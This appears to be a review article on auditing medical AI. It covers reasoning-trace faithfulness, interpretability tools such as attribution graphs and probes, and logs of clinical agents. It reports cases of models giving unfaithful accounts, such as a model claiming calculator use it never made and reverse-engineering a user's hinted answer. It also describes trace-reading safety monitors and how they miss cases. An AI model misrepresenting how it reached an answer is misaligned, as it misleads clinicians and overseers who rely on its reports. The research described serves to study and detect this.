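The study's main result, the 72.9%, is hard to interpret because it combines harmless omissions with real failures like the mountain sickness trace. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A trace also doesn't need to mention a new fact that makes no difference. If the question is which nerve controls the thumb, a faithful trace can ignore a change in the patient's age from 45 to 75.

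The right-hand column is more troubling because the answer changed after 19.5% of the edits, but the trace mentioned the new fact in only about 15% of those cases (2.9 out of 19.5). The models always chose the most probable token, so something about the edit, rather than random sampling, changed the answer. The clinicians also examined 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them harmful. In one case, changing the patient's demographic details turned an apparent case of sepsis into a non-urgent one.

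Two more tests suggest that the models didn't need their traces for these questions. When the researchers cut traces short, deleted steps, reordered them or changed numbers, accuracy barely changed, with a difference of 1.6 percentage points or less for 11 of the 14 models. The researchers also had nine models answer without writing a trace first, and the typical model did about as well. Xu and colleagues therefore call the traces "decorative". They stress that this is a weaker criticism than calling the traces unfaithful, because a trace that doesn't drive the answer may still describe good medical reasons for it.

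This doesn't refute the argument that hard tasks need written working. All four medical studies used multiple-choice exam questions, many of which a model can answer from memory. A chemotherapy dose that takes several steps to calculate would be a better test. Barez and colleagues also expect traces to be more faithful on harder tasks, and want researchers to measure this task by task.

The models tested are another limitation. The 11 behind the 72.9% figure were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Xu and colleagues' three commercial models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, kept or changed their answers in a similar pattern, but the researchers hadn't saved those models' traces. Developers have since released much stronger models than any of these, and their traces could be better or worse.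 Barez and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether larger models give more faithful explanations, including one study that found their explanations were less faithful.

### Who gets to read the trace

Hospitals often can't examine the full reasoning traces of the strongest models because, as Linzmayer and Elhadad point out, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold them. Users may see only the final answer or a summary, which may omit the sentence that would have revealed a problem.

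According to Linzmayer and Elhadad, OpenAI's August 2026 plan for containing its next leading model depends on monitors that read the model's full traces and interrupt high-risk activity. This suggests that OpenAI finds the traces informative enough to act on, at least for detecting dangerous behavior, but it isn't evidence that they explain medical answers faithfully. A hospital that wanted to run a similar monitor on medical advice would have to work from the visible answers. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, the best monitor working from visible answers missed about two-thirds of the answers in which the model had been misled.

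Even without a trace of how the model reached its answer, a doctor can test whether her own suggestion influenced it. If she suspects gout, she can ask about the symptoms without naming gout, then ask again with her suspicion included, repeating each version a few times to allow for chance. If the model recommends testing for an infected joint in the first version and treating gout in the second, her suggestion has probably changed the advice, and the model might never have mentioned it.

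## Can the computation inside the model be read?

A doctor can ask a model the same question with and without her suspected diagnosis to see whether her suggestion changed the advice, but the comparison won't show how it did. If the model's written reasons don't explain this either, researchers can still try to read the computation inside the network. A hospital that could do this reliably would know whether a dose depended on the patient's kidney test, regardless of what the model wrote.

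Researchers can record every number inside a network while it works, change any of them, and rerun the network on the same question, which nobody can do with a doctor's brain. But to explain the network's answer, they still have to work out what those billions of numbers mean.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Finding out what makes each neuron active rarely reveals what a model is computing, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. They likely do so because of superposition, in which a network spreads each concept across several neurons that it also uses for other concepts.

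Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. Pregnancy raises the first neuron by 1, high blood pressure raises the second by 1, and liver disease raises both by 0.7. If both neurons are at 0.7, the text may be about liver disease, or about both pregnancy and high blood pressure, each at a strength of 0.7. Nobody can tell which from the two numbers alone.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate such mixtures. It describes the first network's activity as a combination of features, which are patterns that ideally each stand for one concept, and then tries to rebuild the original activity from them. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) applies the method to a model that reads clinical notes. Training minimizes the sum, over all tokens, of

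(activity − rebuilt activity)² + λ × penalty for active features

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards using few features. In the example, liver disease accounts for the reading with one feature instead of two, so the autoencoder would select it. This is usually a good guess because any piece of text involves only a few of the concepts a network can represent, but it would be wrong for a pregnant patient with high blood pressure.

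Researchers name a feature by looking at the cases in which it is most active. When there are thousands or millions of features, they often have another language model name them. In *Glyph* (2026), which looks for patterns in patient data, a language model compares 20 patients for whom a feature is strongly active with 20 for whom it is nearly inactive, and writes a sentence describing the first group. To test the description, a language model then uses it to sort a shuffled set of patients.

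A feature's name can pass such a test and still be wrong. A feature for patients on oxygen might pass under the name "severe lung disease", because many patients fit both descriptions. *MedSAE* (2025) named features in a model trained on medical images. The most accurate name listed, which described severe fluid in the lungs with trapped air, had a detection accuracy of 82%, and the researchers still wanted medical experts to check the names.

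### From features to an answer

A list of active features doesn't show which of them affected the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* to trace which ones did.

1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate what the network's layers of neurons do, but using features. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
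2. They put the transcoder in place of the neurons, which gives a "replacement model". For the question they are studying, they copy the original model's attention patterns and add error terms for everything the features fail to reproduce.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token of the answer.
4. They remove the weakest parts of the graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behavior the graph explained.
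5. They suppress some of the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The contribution in step 3 is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second. If a pregnancy feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a diagnosis feature, it contributes 2. If blood pressure contributes 1 and everything else together contributes 0.5, pregnancy accounts for 2 of the total of 3.5.

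### A diagnosis the model had not yet written

Lindsey and colleagues tried to read the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered a question about a medical case. A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The researchers asked the model which one other symptom to ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

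The question didn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features that normally respond to text about preeclampsia were active. The pregnancy features contributed most to these preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure features. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. In the graph, the preeclampsia features led to features for its other symptoms, and those led to the answer.

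The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This is much better evidence than the list of active features, because a feature can be active without affecting anything.

After its answer, the model wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, so a doctor would have learned the diagnosis by reading on. The graph added evidence that this part of the written rationale was faithful to the model's computation.

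Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case, and a harder one gave a less clear result. In the harder case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Its written reasons mentioned heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Asking about chest pain is a good way to tell these apart. But the listed symptoms contributed only weakly to the features for acute coronary syndrome, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

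### Finding a false account

Attribution graphs also showed how Claude added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer by combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92", and another found the last digit using the memorized fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The researchers found the same features active when they traced the answer in the conversation where the model claimed to have used the schoolbook method.

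A trigonometry problem is a more relevant example for medicine. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it can't do directly. In one version, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user mentioned getting 4 by hand, and the model then wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. According to the graph, the model had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

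When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to match it. On an easier problem, which needed only the square root of 64, the model gave the right answer whatever they suggested.

If a doctor mentions the dose she has in mind, she could get a similar response, with an adjustment for kidney function chosen to produce her number. Repeating the question without her dose might reveal that it had influenced the answer. The graph identified the specific step that the model had made up, but it couldn't show why the model used the hint, because the method copies attention patterns without explaining them. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find, which an auditor often wouldn't.

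### How much the method misses

The method worked for about a quarter of the prompts, and these examples come from that group. Lindsey and colleagues warn that even the graphs for those prompts show only a small fraction of what the model does.

The replacement model is also an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues compared it with the original, a small 18-layer model, on tokens that the original predicted correctly but without high confidence. The two models had the same first choice in 50% of cases. The error terms make the outputs match for a particular question, but nobody can interpret those terms, and the corrected copy may still reach its output in a different way from the original.

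Lindsey and colleagues say understanding a graph usually takes one to two hours when the method works, and longer with follow-up tests. Each graph explains one token. An auditor who made one graph for each of 20 answers would need 20 to 40 hours if every attempt took that long, and might understand five of the graphs.

Finding nothing wrong would not reassure an auditor much. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous habit, and her method would detect it a quarter of the time. If she finds nothing, her estimate falls only to 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.90), or about 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point without numbers when they caution against overstating how ready their method is for safety audits.

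She would also need the model's weights, the internal numbers that training produced. The software package *circuit-tracer* lets other people make attribution graphs, but only for models that already have transcoders. A hospital that sends its questions to a commercial model over the internet has neither the weights nor the transcoders.

### Do simpler tools work better?

Even with full access to a model, researchers disagree about whether sparse features are worth using. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three criticisms from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on sparse features did worse than logistic regression. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary prompts changed a model's behavior more effectively than sparse features did, and that simple averages of the model's activity were better for detecting concepts.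 Karvonen and colleagues found that an autoencoder could score well on the usual quality measures without being useful for other tasks.

If an auditor wants to know whether a model's activity contains a sign of sepsis, these results favor a simple classifier, but she has to think of sepsis first. Lindsey and colleagues reply that simple tools are good for testing a hypothesis, and that coming up with one is often the hard part. For example, nobody would train a classifier to look for a rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients unless they already suspected the model had learned it.

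Some later results are also more favorable to sparse features. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports better detection of invented facts using only 100 features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten features retained 87.8% of image models' performance with their full activity. A person can read ten features if their names are accurate, unlike thousands of unnamed numbers.

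Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoided machine-written names by using discharge summaries that medical coders had labeled. They grouped the main diagnoses into 17 broad categories, such as circulatory or respiratory disease, and looked for features that matched them in 11 open models. The best single features had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. In ten of the 11 models, a classifier that used all the activity had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93, so a single feature sometimes did nearly as well as the classifier.

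The features also seemed to respond to more than disease names. Of the ten best features for a category, only two or three were active when the researchers entered a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", and almost none were active on text about sports or food. Contrary to the critics, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that directions built from sparse features changed the model's output more than simple averages did. Still, a doctor can tell a heart case from a lung case by reading the summary, and needs help with finer distinctions, such as whether the model treated an old potassium result as a current one.

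### Words the model hasn't written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for reading a model's internal activity as words without training an autoencoder. The lens measures which tokens a piece of that activity makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

For each layer, the researchers calculated how small changes in activity affect the end of the network, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The average is a large table of numbers, J. To read the activity at that layer, they calculate

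token scores = final step(J × activity)

where the final step is the one the model normally uses to turn its last layer into probabilities. The averaging matters because activity can lead to a word in one context for reasons that apply only there.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In other examples, it produced words about a bug in code and suspicious instructions hidden in search results. When the researchers suppressed the activity that the lens reads, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This suggests the model uses this activity to reason.

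A lens like this could show that a model had represented a diagnosis it didn't mention. The basic version covers only words that are a single token, but many medical terms take several. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer terms. They also found that readings from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise. A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate, so "penicillin" and "allergy" could appear for a patient who has the allergy or for one whose specialist has ruled it out.

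*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) tests a tool that describes a clinical model's activity in plain language. The tool is itself a model, trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activity. The researchers propose it as a safety monitor that clinicians could read. But a description could allow most of the activity to be rebuilt and still include an invented symptom, so the descriptions would also need to be tested for faithfulness.

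### From features to biology

Researchers also want to learn biology from what models have learned. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a protein's raw sequence, and the lens produced words for the protein's function. This suggests that a general language model can connect a sequence with a function, but the example doesn't reveal new biology.

To lead to a biological discovery, a reading of the model would have to suggest a function nobody had recorded, and a laboratory would have to confirm it. A model trained on protein or DNA sequences might contain features for patterns that biologists haven't named yet. Using a language model to name the features could hide these patterns, because it will tend to describe an unfamiliar pattern in familiar terms. A biologist could test how much a feature matters to the model by suppressing it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with a feature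 for preeclampsia. But this would show only that the model uses the pattern, and the model could still be wrong about the protein.

### Detecting a mistake and correcting it

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these methods can prevent errors, which matters most for patients. It used 400 written cases and patient messages, 144 of which doctors had judged to contain a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged only 65 of the 144. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones. It had an AUC of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

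Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its answers. The true gap is probably much smaller. An AUC and a share of detected hazards are different measures, so the difference between them doesn't mean much. The software that scored the answers also missed some warnings, and an improved version raised the measured detection rate from 45% to 73%.

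The dataset may also have made hazardous cases easier for the probe to detect. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only recognized which cases a doctor had written would correctly rank 67% (0.92 × 0.73) of the pairs of one hazardous and one harmless case. In another 30% of pairs, both cases came from the same source, and the probe would get half of those right by chance, for an AUC of about 0.83. The pneumonia X-rays from two hospitals had the same problem.

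The researchers then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the model's internal activity as it ran, a method called steering. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in layer of named medical concepts. The table shows the effect on hazardous cases.

| What the researchers changed | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: concepts related to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
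| Steerling-8B: random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activity at layer 22, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: activity at layer 23, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best method corrected 24% of Qwen's missed hazards by pushing its activity towards the pattern typical of hazards it had detected. The comparison doesn't show whether the method also caused false alarms in harmless cases. In Steerling-8B, changing relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones.

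The result for sparse features is weak evidence against them, because Basu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on only these 400 cases. It used an average of 1,455 features per token, which is not very sparse. The autoencoder in *PSF-Med* (2026), which studied a medical model, was about the same size but used about 77.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had a similar problem with exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, sometimes answered a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but incorrectly in the others. Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model away from such mistakes, and none reliably improved its accuracy on 1,273 questions. Steering along a direction shared by several kinds of mistakes lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

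Liu's explanation is that the signal for a mistake overlaps with activity the model needs to answer the question. In the two-neuron example, turning up "liver disease" also raises the readings for pregnancy and high blood pressure. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports the same pattern for invented medical facts, where neurons that helped detect them were not reliable targets for control.

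Vaidyanathan and colleagues had more success, but steering added only 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per 100 cases in the Qwen models. All these experiments used fairly small open models, so steering may work better or worse in the strongest current ones.

A reading could still be useful as a warning, even if nobody can use it to correct the answer. Liu's probe for wrong answers had an AUC of 0.61 on new questions, slightly better than the other single-run measures of uncertainty. Taking the most common of ten answers, which doesn't require looking inside the model, raised accuracy by 7.4 points but took ten times as much computation.

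### What a hospital could use today

A doctor can't use these methods during an appointment. An attribution graph is more useful after a serious accident, when an investigator can spend days on one answer. The investigator would need the exact version of the model, its weights and a transcoder, and might still learn nothing. If the hospital uses a closed commercial model, only the developer can do this work.

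A hospital that runs its own open model could use a probe as an alarm, as Basu and colleagues suggest, and have a nurse review the cases it flags. About 6% of the real patient messages in their study contained a hazard. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages. Out of 1,000 messages, it would flag 54 of the 60 hazards and 94 harmless messages. The nurse would read 148 messages instead of 1,000 but would not see the other six hazards.

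She couldn't tell from the probe why it flagged a message, because the probe is a formula applied to thousands of unnamed numbers. The hospital would have to validate it on its own patients, and again after replacing the model, since the same numbers could mean something else in the new one. The hospital should also compare the probe with an ordinary classifier that reads only the patient's message. If the classifier did as well, the hospital could use it with any model, including a closed one, and wouldn't need to read the model's activity for this task.

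## Can a long series of decisions be audited?

The nurse who reads flagged messages judges one message at a time. An agent that investigates a patient's symptoms may take 30 actions before it gives an answer, and the results it sees depend on what it chose to ask for. If it makes a mistake early on, everything afterwards can still look consistent.

*MTDiag* (2026), a set of test dialogues, includes an example in which a patient has had a headache for about three weeks. The model's first hypothesis is migraine, and its questions cover only stress, screen time, hydration and family history. It then diagnoses a tension headache and misses giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. A doctor who checked the model's reasons against the patient's answers might find nothing false, because the error lies in the questions it left out, such as whether chewing hurts.

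### How early findings steer later ones

Recent models still give too much weight to what comes first. *CLIMB* (2026) tested them on patients with two equally severe illnesses, and GPT-5.6 was about twice as likely to identify the illness whose findings came first in the consultation as the other one. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), striking early findings, such as laboratory results, led models to commit to wrong diagnoses. Accuracy largely recovered when the researchers asked for a diagnosis only after the models had all the facts. An agent can't wait for all the facts, because it needs an early suspicion to decide what to order next.

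Later evidence doesn't always correct an early mistake. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) describes a model that continued to favor a diagnosis of melanoma under a patient's nail after a magnified examination, an MRI scan and a tissue sample had all pointed to a benign growth.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models recover from early mistakes. The study gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, and in each round the models had to request information before giving a diagnosis. Of 323 first diagnoses that were not fully correct, 212 (66%) were still not fully correct at the end, partly because the last round demanded a more precise diagnosis. Models differed greatly, with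 Claude Opus 4.5 correcting all six of its early mistakes and Qwen3 Next 80B correcting one of 14.

The models obtained 57% of the available information in the first round but only 26% in the last, when some requested just one or two items. Among the 17 models with full reasoning traces, 91% of the traces still reached a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. Models with better-rated reasoning tended to be more accurate, but a high rating is weak evidence that a particular diagnosis is right.

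### Tests that made models ask for information

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind, which used the hospital records of 2,400 real patients. Each had one of four common causes of abdominal pain, such as appendicitis or pancreatitis. The models started with the patient's history and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from using commercial services, so they tested Llama 2 and models derived from it, which are weak by current standards.

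Three models attempted the full task. Their accuracy ranged from 46% to 55%, which was 11 to 13 percentage points lower than when they received all the information at once. They also did not consistently follow guidelines. All four guidelines recommend a physical examination, preferably first, but one model requested it for only 64% of patients. Another ordered pancreatic enzyme tests for only 57% of the patients with pancreatitis. The models rarely recommended removing part of a perforated colon when a patient needed it.

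The researchers then gave the models all the information but changed the order of the examination, laboratory results and scans. This alone changed one model's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 percentage points. The best order differed between diseases, so a doctor would have had to guess the disease before knowing which order to use.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft included the cost of tests in their assessment. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. A player sees two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions or orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. One model holds the case file and reveals only what the player asks for, and another judges the diagnosis. Each visit costs $300, and tests have realistic US prices.

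They also built a system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks for consistency. The table shows results for the panel and for models working alone.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
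| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 focused too narrowly on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons in the first round, asked about hand sanitizer and solved the case for $795.

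The comparison with doctors is less impressive than it looks. All 21 doctors were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists, and they could not use search engines or consult colleagues. They worked on only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. This difference probably didn't favor the models, which tended to do better on the 56. None of the patients was healthy, so the results don't show how often the panel would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone who just had a cold.

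### How a failure rate can exceed 80%

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 written cases that unfolded in stages, from the list of possible diagnoses to treatment. The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about possible diagnoses. They did best on the final diagnosis, which they got right more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the research.

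Yet the models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. The questions asked for every correct option, and Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it was fully correct. If a model independently judges each of ten options with 85% accuracy, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fails about 80% of the time.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. The failure rate alone doesn't establish this, because a model that lists eight of nine possible diseases counts as a failure, just like a model that lists one. The researchers also turned off optional reasoning settings, and they didn't test doctors, so we don't know how many would have passed. But leaving out even one disease can be serious if the patient has it, because an agent is unlikely to order a test for a disease it hasn't considered.

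### Agents that work in patient records

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a copy of a working record system. Its 100 tasks are based on real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. To complete a task, an agent has to search the patient's record, reach a conclusion, place orders and write a note. It does this through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as "find this patient's potassium results".

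GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 32% on a single attempt. The scoring is strict here too, because an agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task. Tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average, so an agent with an independent 89% chance of passing each one would complete only about 46% of tasks. Most reasoning failures were omissions, such as a missing dose or safety warning, and outright wrong conclusions were rare. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which adds conversations with simulated patients, also found that the strongest models were far from reliable.

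In one failed run, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a wrong conclusion that looked convincing. The patient was a 69-year-old woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol because the brain doesn't signal for it. The model found a phone note that recorded this diagnosis and its cause, and described it as "very informative". It then wrote a long plan for *primary* adrenal insufficiency, in which the glands themselves fail. The plan cited her real blood results and added fludrocortisone, a drug she didn't need and that can raise blood pressure, even though she already had high blood pressure.

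A doctor who checked the quoted results would have found them in the record. But to catch the error, the doctor would have had to find the note among the results of 44 tool calls, or notice that the woman's aldosterone, a hormone that usually falls in the primary form, wasn't low.

### What small errors add up to

Suppose an agent takes 30 steps, and each has a 98% chance of being right regardless of the others. The chance that all 30 are right is

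0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

so 45% of runs contain at least one error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls this kind of calculation a useful starting point but not an established law. Steps are not really independent, and this can make the result either too optimistic or too pessimistic.

It's too optimistic if the 98% comes from testing steps one at a time, with no earlier mistakes for the agent to build on. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's own errors make further errors more likely. The paper estimates that roughly 20% to 48% of failures on three general tests of agents resembled this pattern.

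The calculation is too pessimistic if agents can notice and correct their errors, because a run with a mistake can still succeed. More steps can also mean more checking. GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task and completed more tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, which made about 25. Liu and colleagues think GPT-5.5's deeper searching helped.

When errors cluster in a few runs, a reviewer who reads only a sample can easily miss them. In 100 runs of 30 steps, an error rate of 2% means 60 errors. If the errors are independent, about 45 runs contain at least one, and a reviewer who reads ten runs will almost certainly find some. If the errors come in groups of 12, only five runs contain errors, and the reviewer has a 58% chance of seeing none of them. *The Horizon Gap* suggests that real agents are closer to the second case, with runs that go either well or badly wrong.

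### What an auditor can use

Most audits will have to be selective because reading every step would take too long. At two minutes per step, an auditor would need an hour to read a 30-step run, and a hospital with 50 runs a day would need 50 hours of reading each day. The doctors in Nori and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case, so a full audit could take about five times as long as working through the case without an agent.

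An audit starts with a log of every action the agent took and every result it received. An auditor can use the log to find that an agent never looked up a kidney test, or that it ordered a drug after reading about an allergy. The log can also reveal failures unrelated to reasoning. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs by one non-medical system. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the coordinating model, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. If someone had asked a model to explain one of those answers, it would have given reasons for a decision it had not made.

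A log records what the agent did without explaining why. The adrenal log shows that the agent retrieved the phone note, but not why the note didn't change its conclusion. The agent's comments between steps might suggest a reason, but they may be no more faithful than other reasoning traces.

The hospital also needs to record the model's version, settings and standing instructions, and keep a copy of the patient's record as it was at the time of each decision. An auditor can then see, for example, that a series of bad doses began the day somebody rewrote the instructions, although these details won't reveal an error by themselves.

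With all of this, an auditor can replay the run by giving the same model the same inputs and tool results. If the error recurs, it probably wasn't a fluke. If it doesn't, the cause may be chance or something missing from the log. A replay becomes impossible once the developer withdraws that version of the model. The replay should run in a copy of the record system, as in PhysicianBench, because otherwise it could prescribe a drug a second time. Wang and colleagues cite cases in which restored agents repeated actions they had already taken, including payments.

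Getting the same result repeatedly doesn't make it right. In three tries at each PhysicianBench task, GPT-5.5 would have completed 84% of the tasks at least once if its attempts had been independent. It completed 57% and failed all three tries on the other 43%.

Resampling can narrow down where a run went wrong. The auditor keeps the log up to a chosen step and has the model continue from there many times, as Linzmayer and Elhadad did with partial reasoning traces. Suppose 18 of 20 continuations reach the right diagnosis when they start just before a step, but only 4 of 20 do when they start just after it. That step probably caused the error. Testing every step of a 30-step run would take 600 continuations. If the run went wrong at only one point, the auditor can start in the middle and keep halving the range, which takes about 100.

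This is stronger evidence than a log alone because it shows that a step affected the outcome, but it doesn't show why the model took the step. In a continuation, the agent may also request a test that nobody performed on the real patient. Nori and colleagues first had their software reply that such results weren't available, but this hinted to players that they were on the wrong track, so they had it invent plausible results. An auditor who does the same will learn what the agent would have done with an invented result, and that result may differ from what the real test would have found.

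Reviewing a random sample of runs shows how often common problems occur. If reviewers read 60 runs, at an hour each, and find no serious error, the 3/n rule implies only that the true rate is probably below 5%. Reviewers also can't use the sample to explain what happened to a patient whose run wasn't in it.

Auditors can look for warning signs instead of choosing runs at random. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of non-medical agents in detail and found that the original fault typically occurred about 18% of the way through, or around step five or six in a run of 30. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A reviewer who looked for contradictions might therefore catch many errors without knowing what caused them. However, the researchers studied only failures, so they don't know how often similar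 contradictions in successful runs would cause false alarms. They also used a language model, Claude, for the detailed analysis. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models reviewing agents' logs tend to miss factual errors that are small or buried in long text, so they may overlook the kind of detail that matters in a patient's record.

### Are agents easier to audit than single answers?

A long series of decisions is in one respect easier to audit than a single answer. When a model receives a whole patient record and gives one answer, nobody can see which parts of the record it used. An agent has to request information, so a reviewer can see what it requested. Hager and colleagues could tell that models skipped physical examinations only because the models had to request them. Braitsch and colleagues found that models that obtained more of the available information were generally more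 accurate, so a hospital could flag any run in which the agent requested very little.

Software can do some of this checking by itself. PhysicianBench uses code to confirm that an order exists with the right drug and dose, so nobody has to interpret the agent's reasons. The most common action failure for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 was to recommend something in the note without ordering it, and a program could compare the note with the orders. People would still have to settle some cases. Liu and colleagues count a missing cardiology referral as one of the errors in the adrenal case, but the plan recommended the referral only if the woman's blood pressure stayed poorly controlled for four to six weeks.

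Being able to see an agent's actions helps less when the problem is something the agent left out. The log of the headache conversation contains all of the model's questions, but a reviewer has to know about giant cell arteritis to notice which ones are missing. The log may also be read too late. A doctor can ignore a bad paragraph, but if an agent has ordered a drug, the patient may already have taken it.

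A hospital can reduce that risk by checking the log before an action takes effect. It might block any dose of a drug that the kidneys clear until the agent has retrieved a recent kidney test and a doctor has approved the order. The hospital doesn't need to know why the agent chose the dose to do this. But the agent could still use the test result incorrectly, and the doctor would have to catch that mistake.

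## Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

A doctor who has to approve an agent's order will often see some reasons for it. Amann and colleagues expect such reasons to expose errors. For example, a doctor might read that the model relied on last year's blood pressure and reject its advice. The opposite prediction is that reasons make errors more persuasive, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a judge who believes a convincing but false explanation.

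A doctor's overall accuracy doesn't show whether she can tell a model's right predictions from its wrong ones. If the model is right in 80% of cases, a doctor who always follows it is also right in 80%, so an explanation that makes her less critical may well raise her accuracy. To test whether explanations help clinicians catch errors, an experiment has to compare how often they follow the model's wrong answers when they see an explanation and when they don't.

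### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. Twenty-four worked alone. The others saw output from a 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats: a bare answer (24 radiologists), a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each (30), or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (23).

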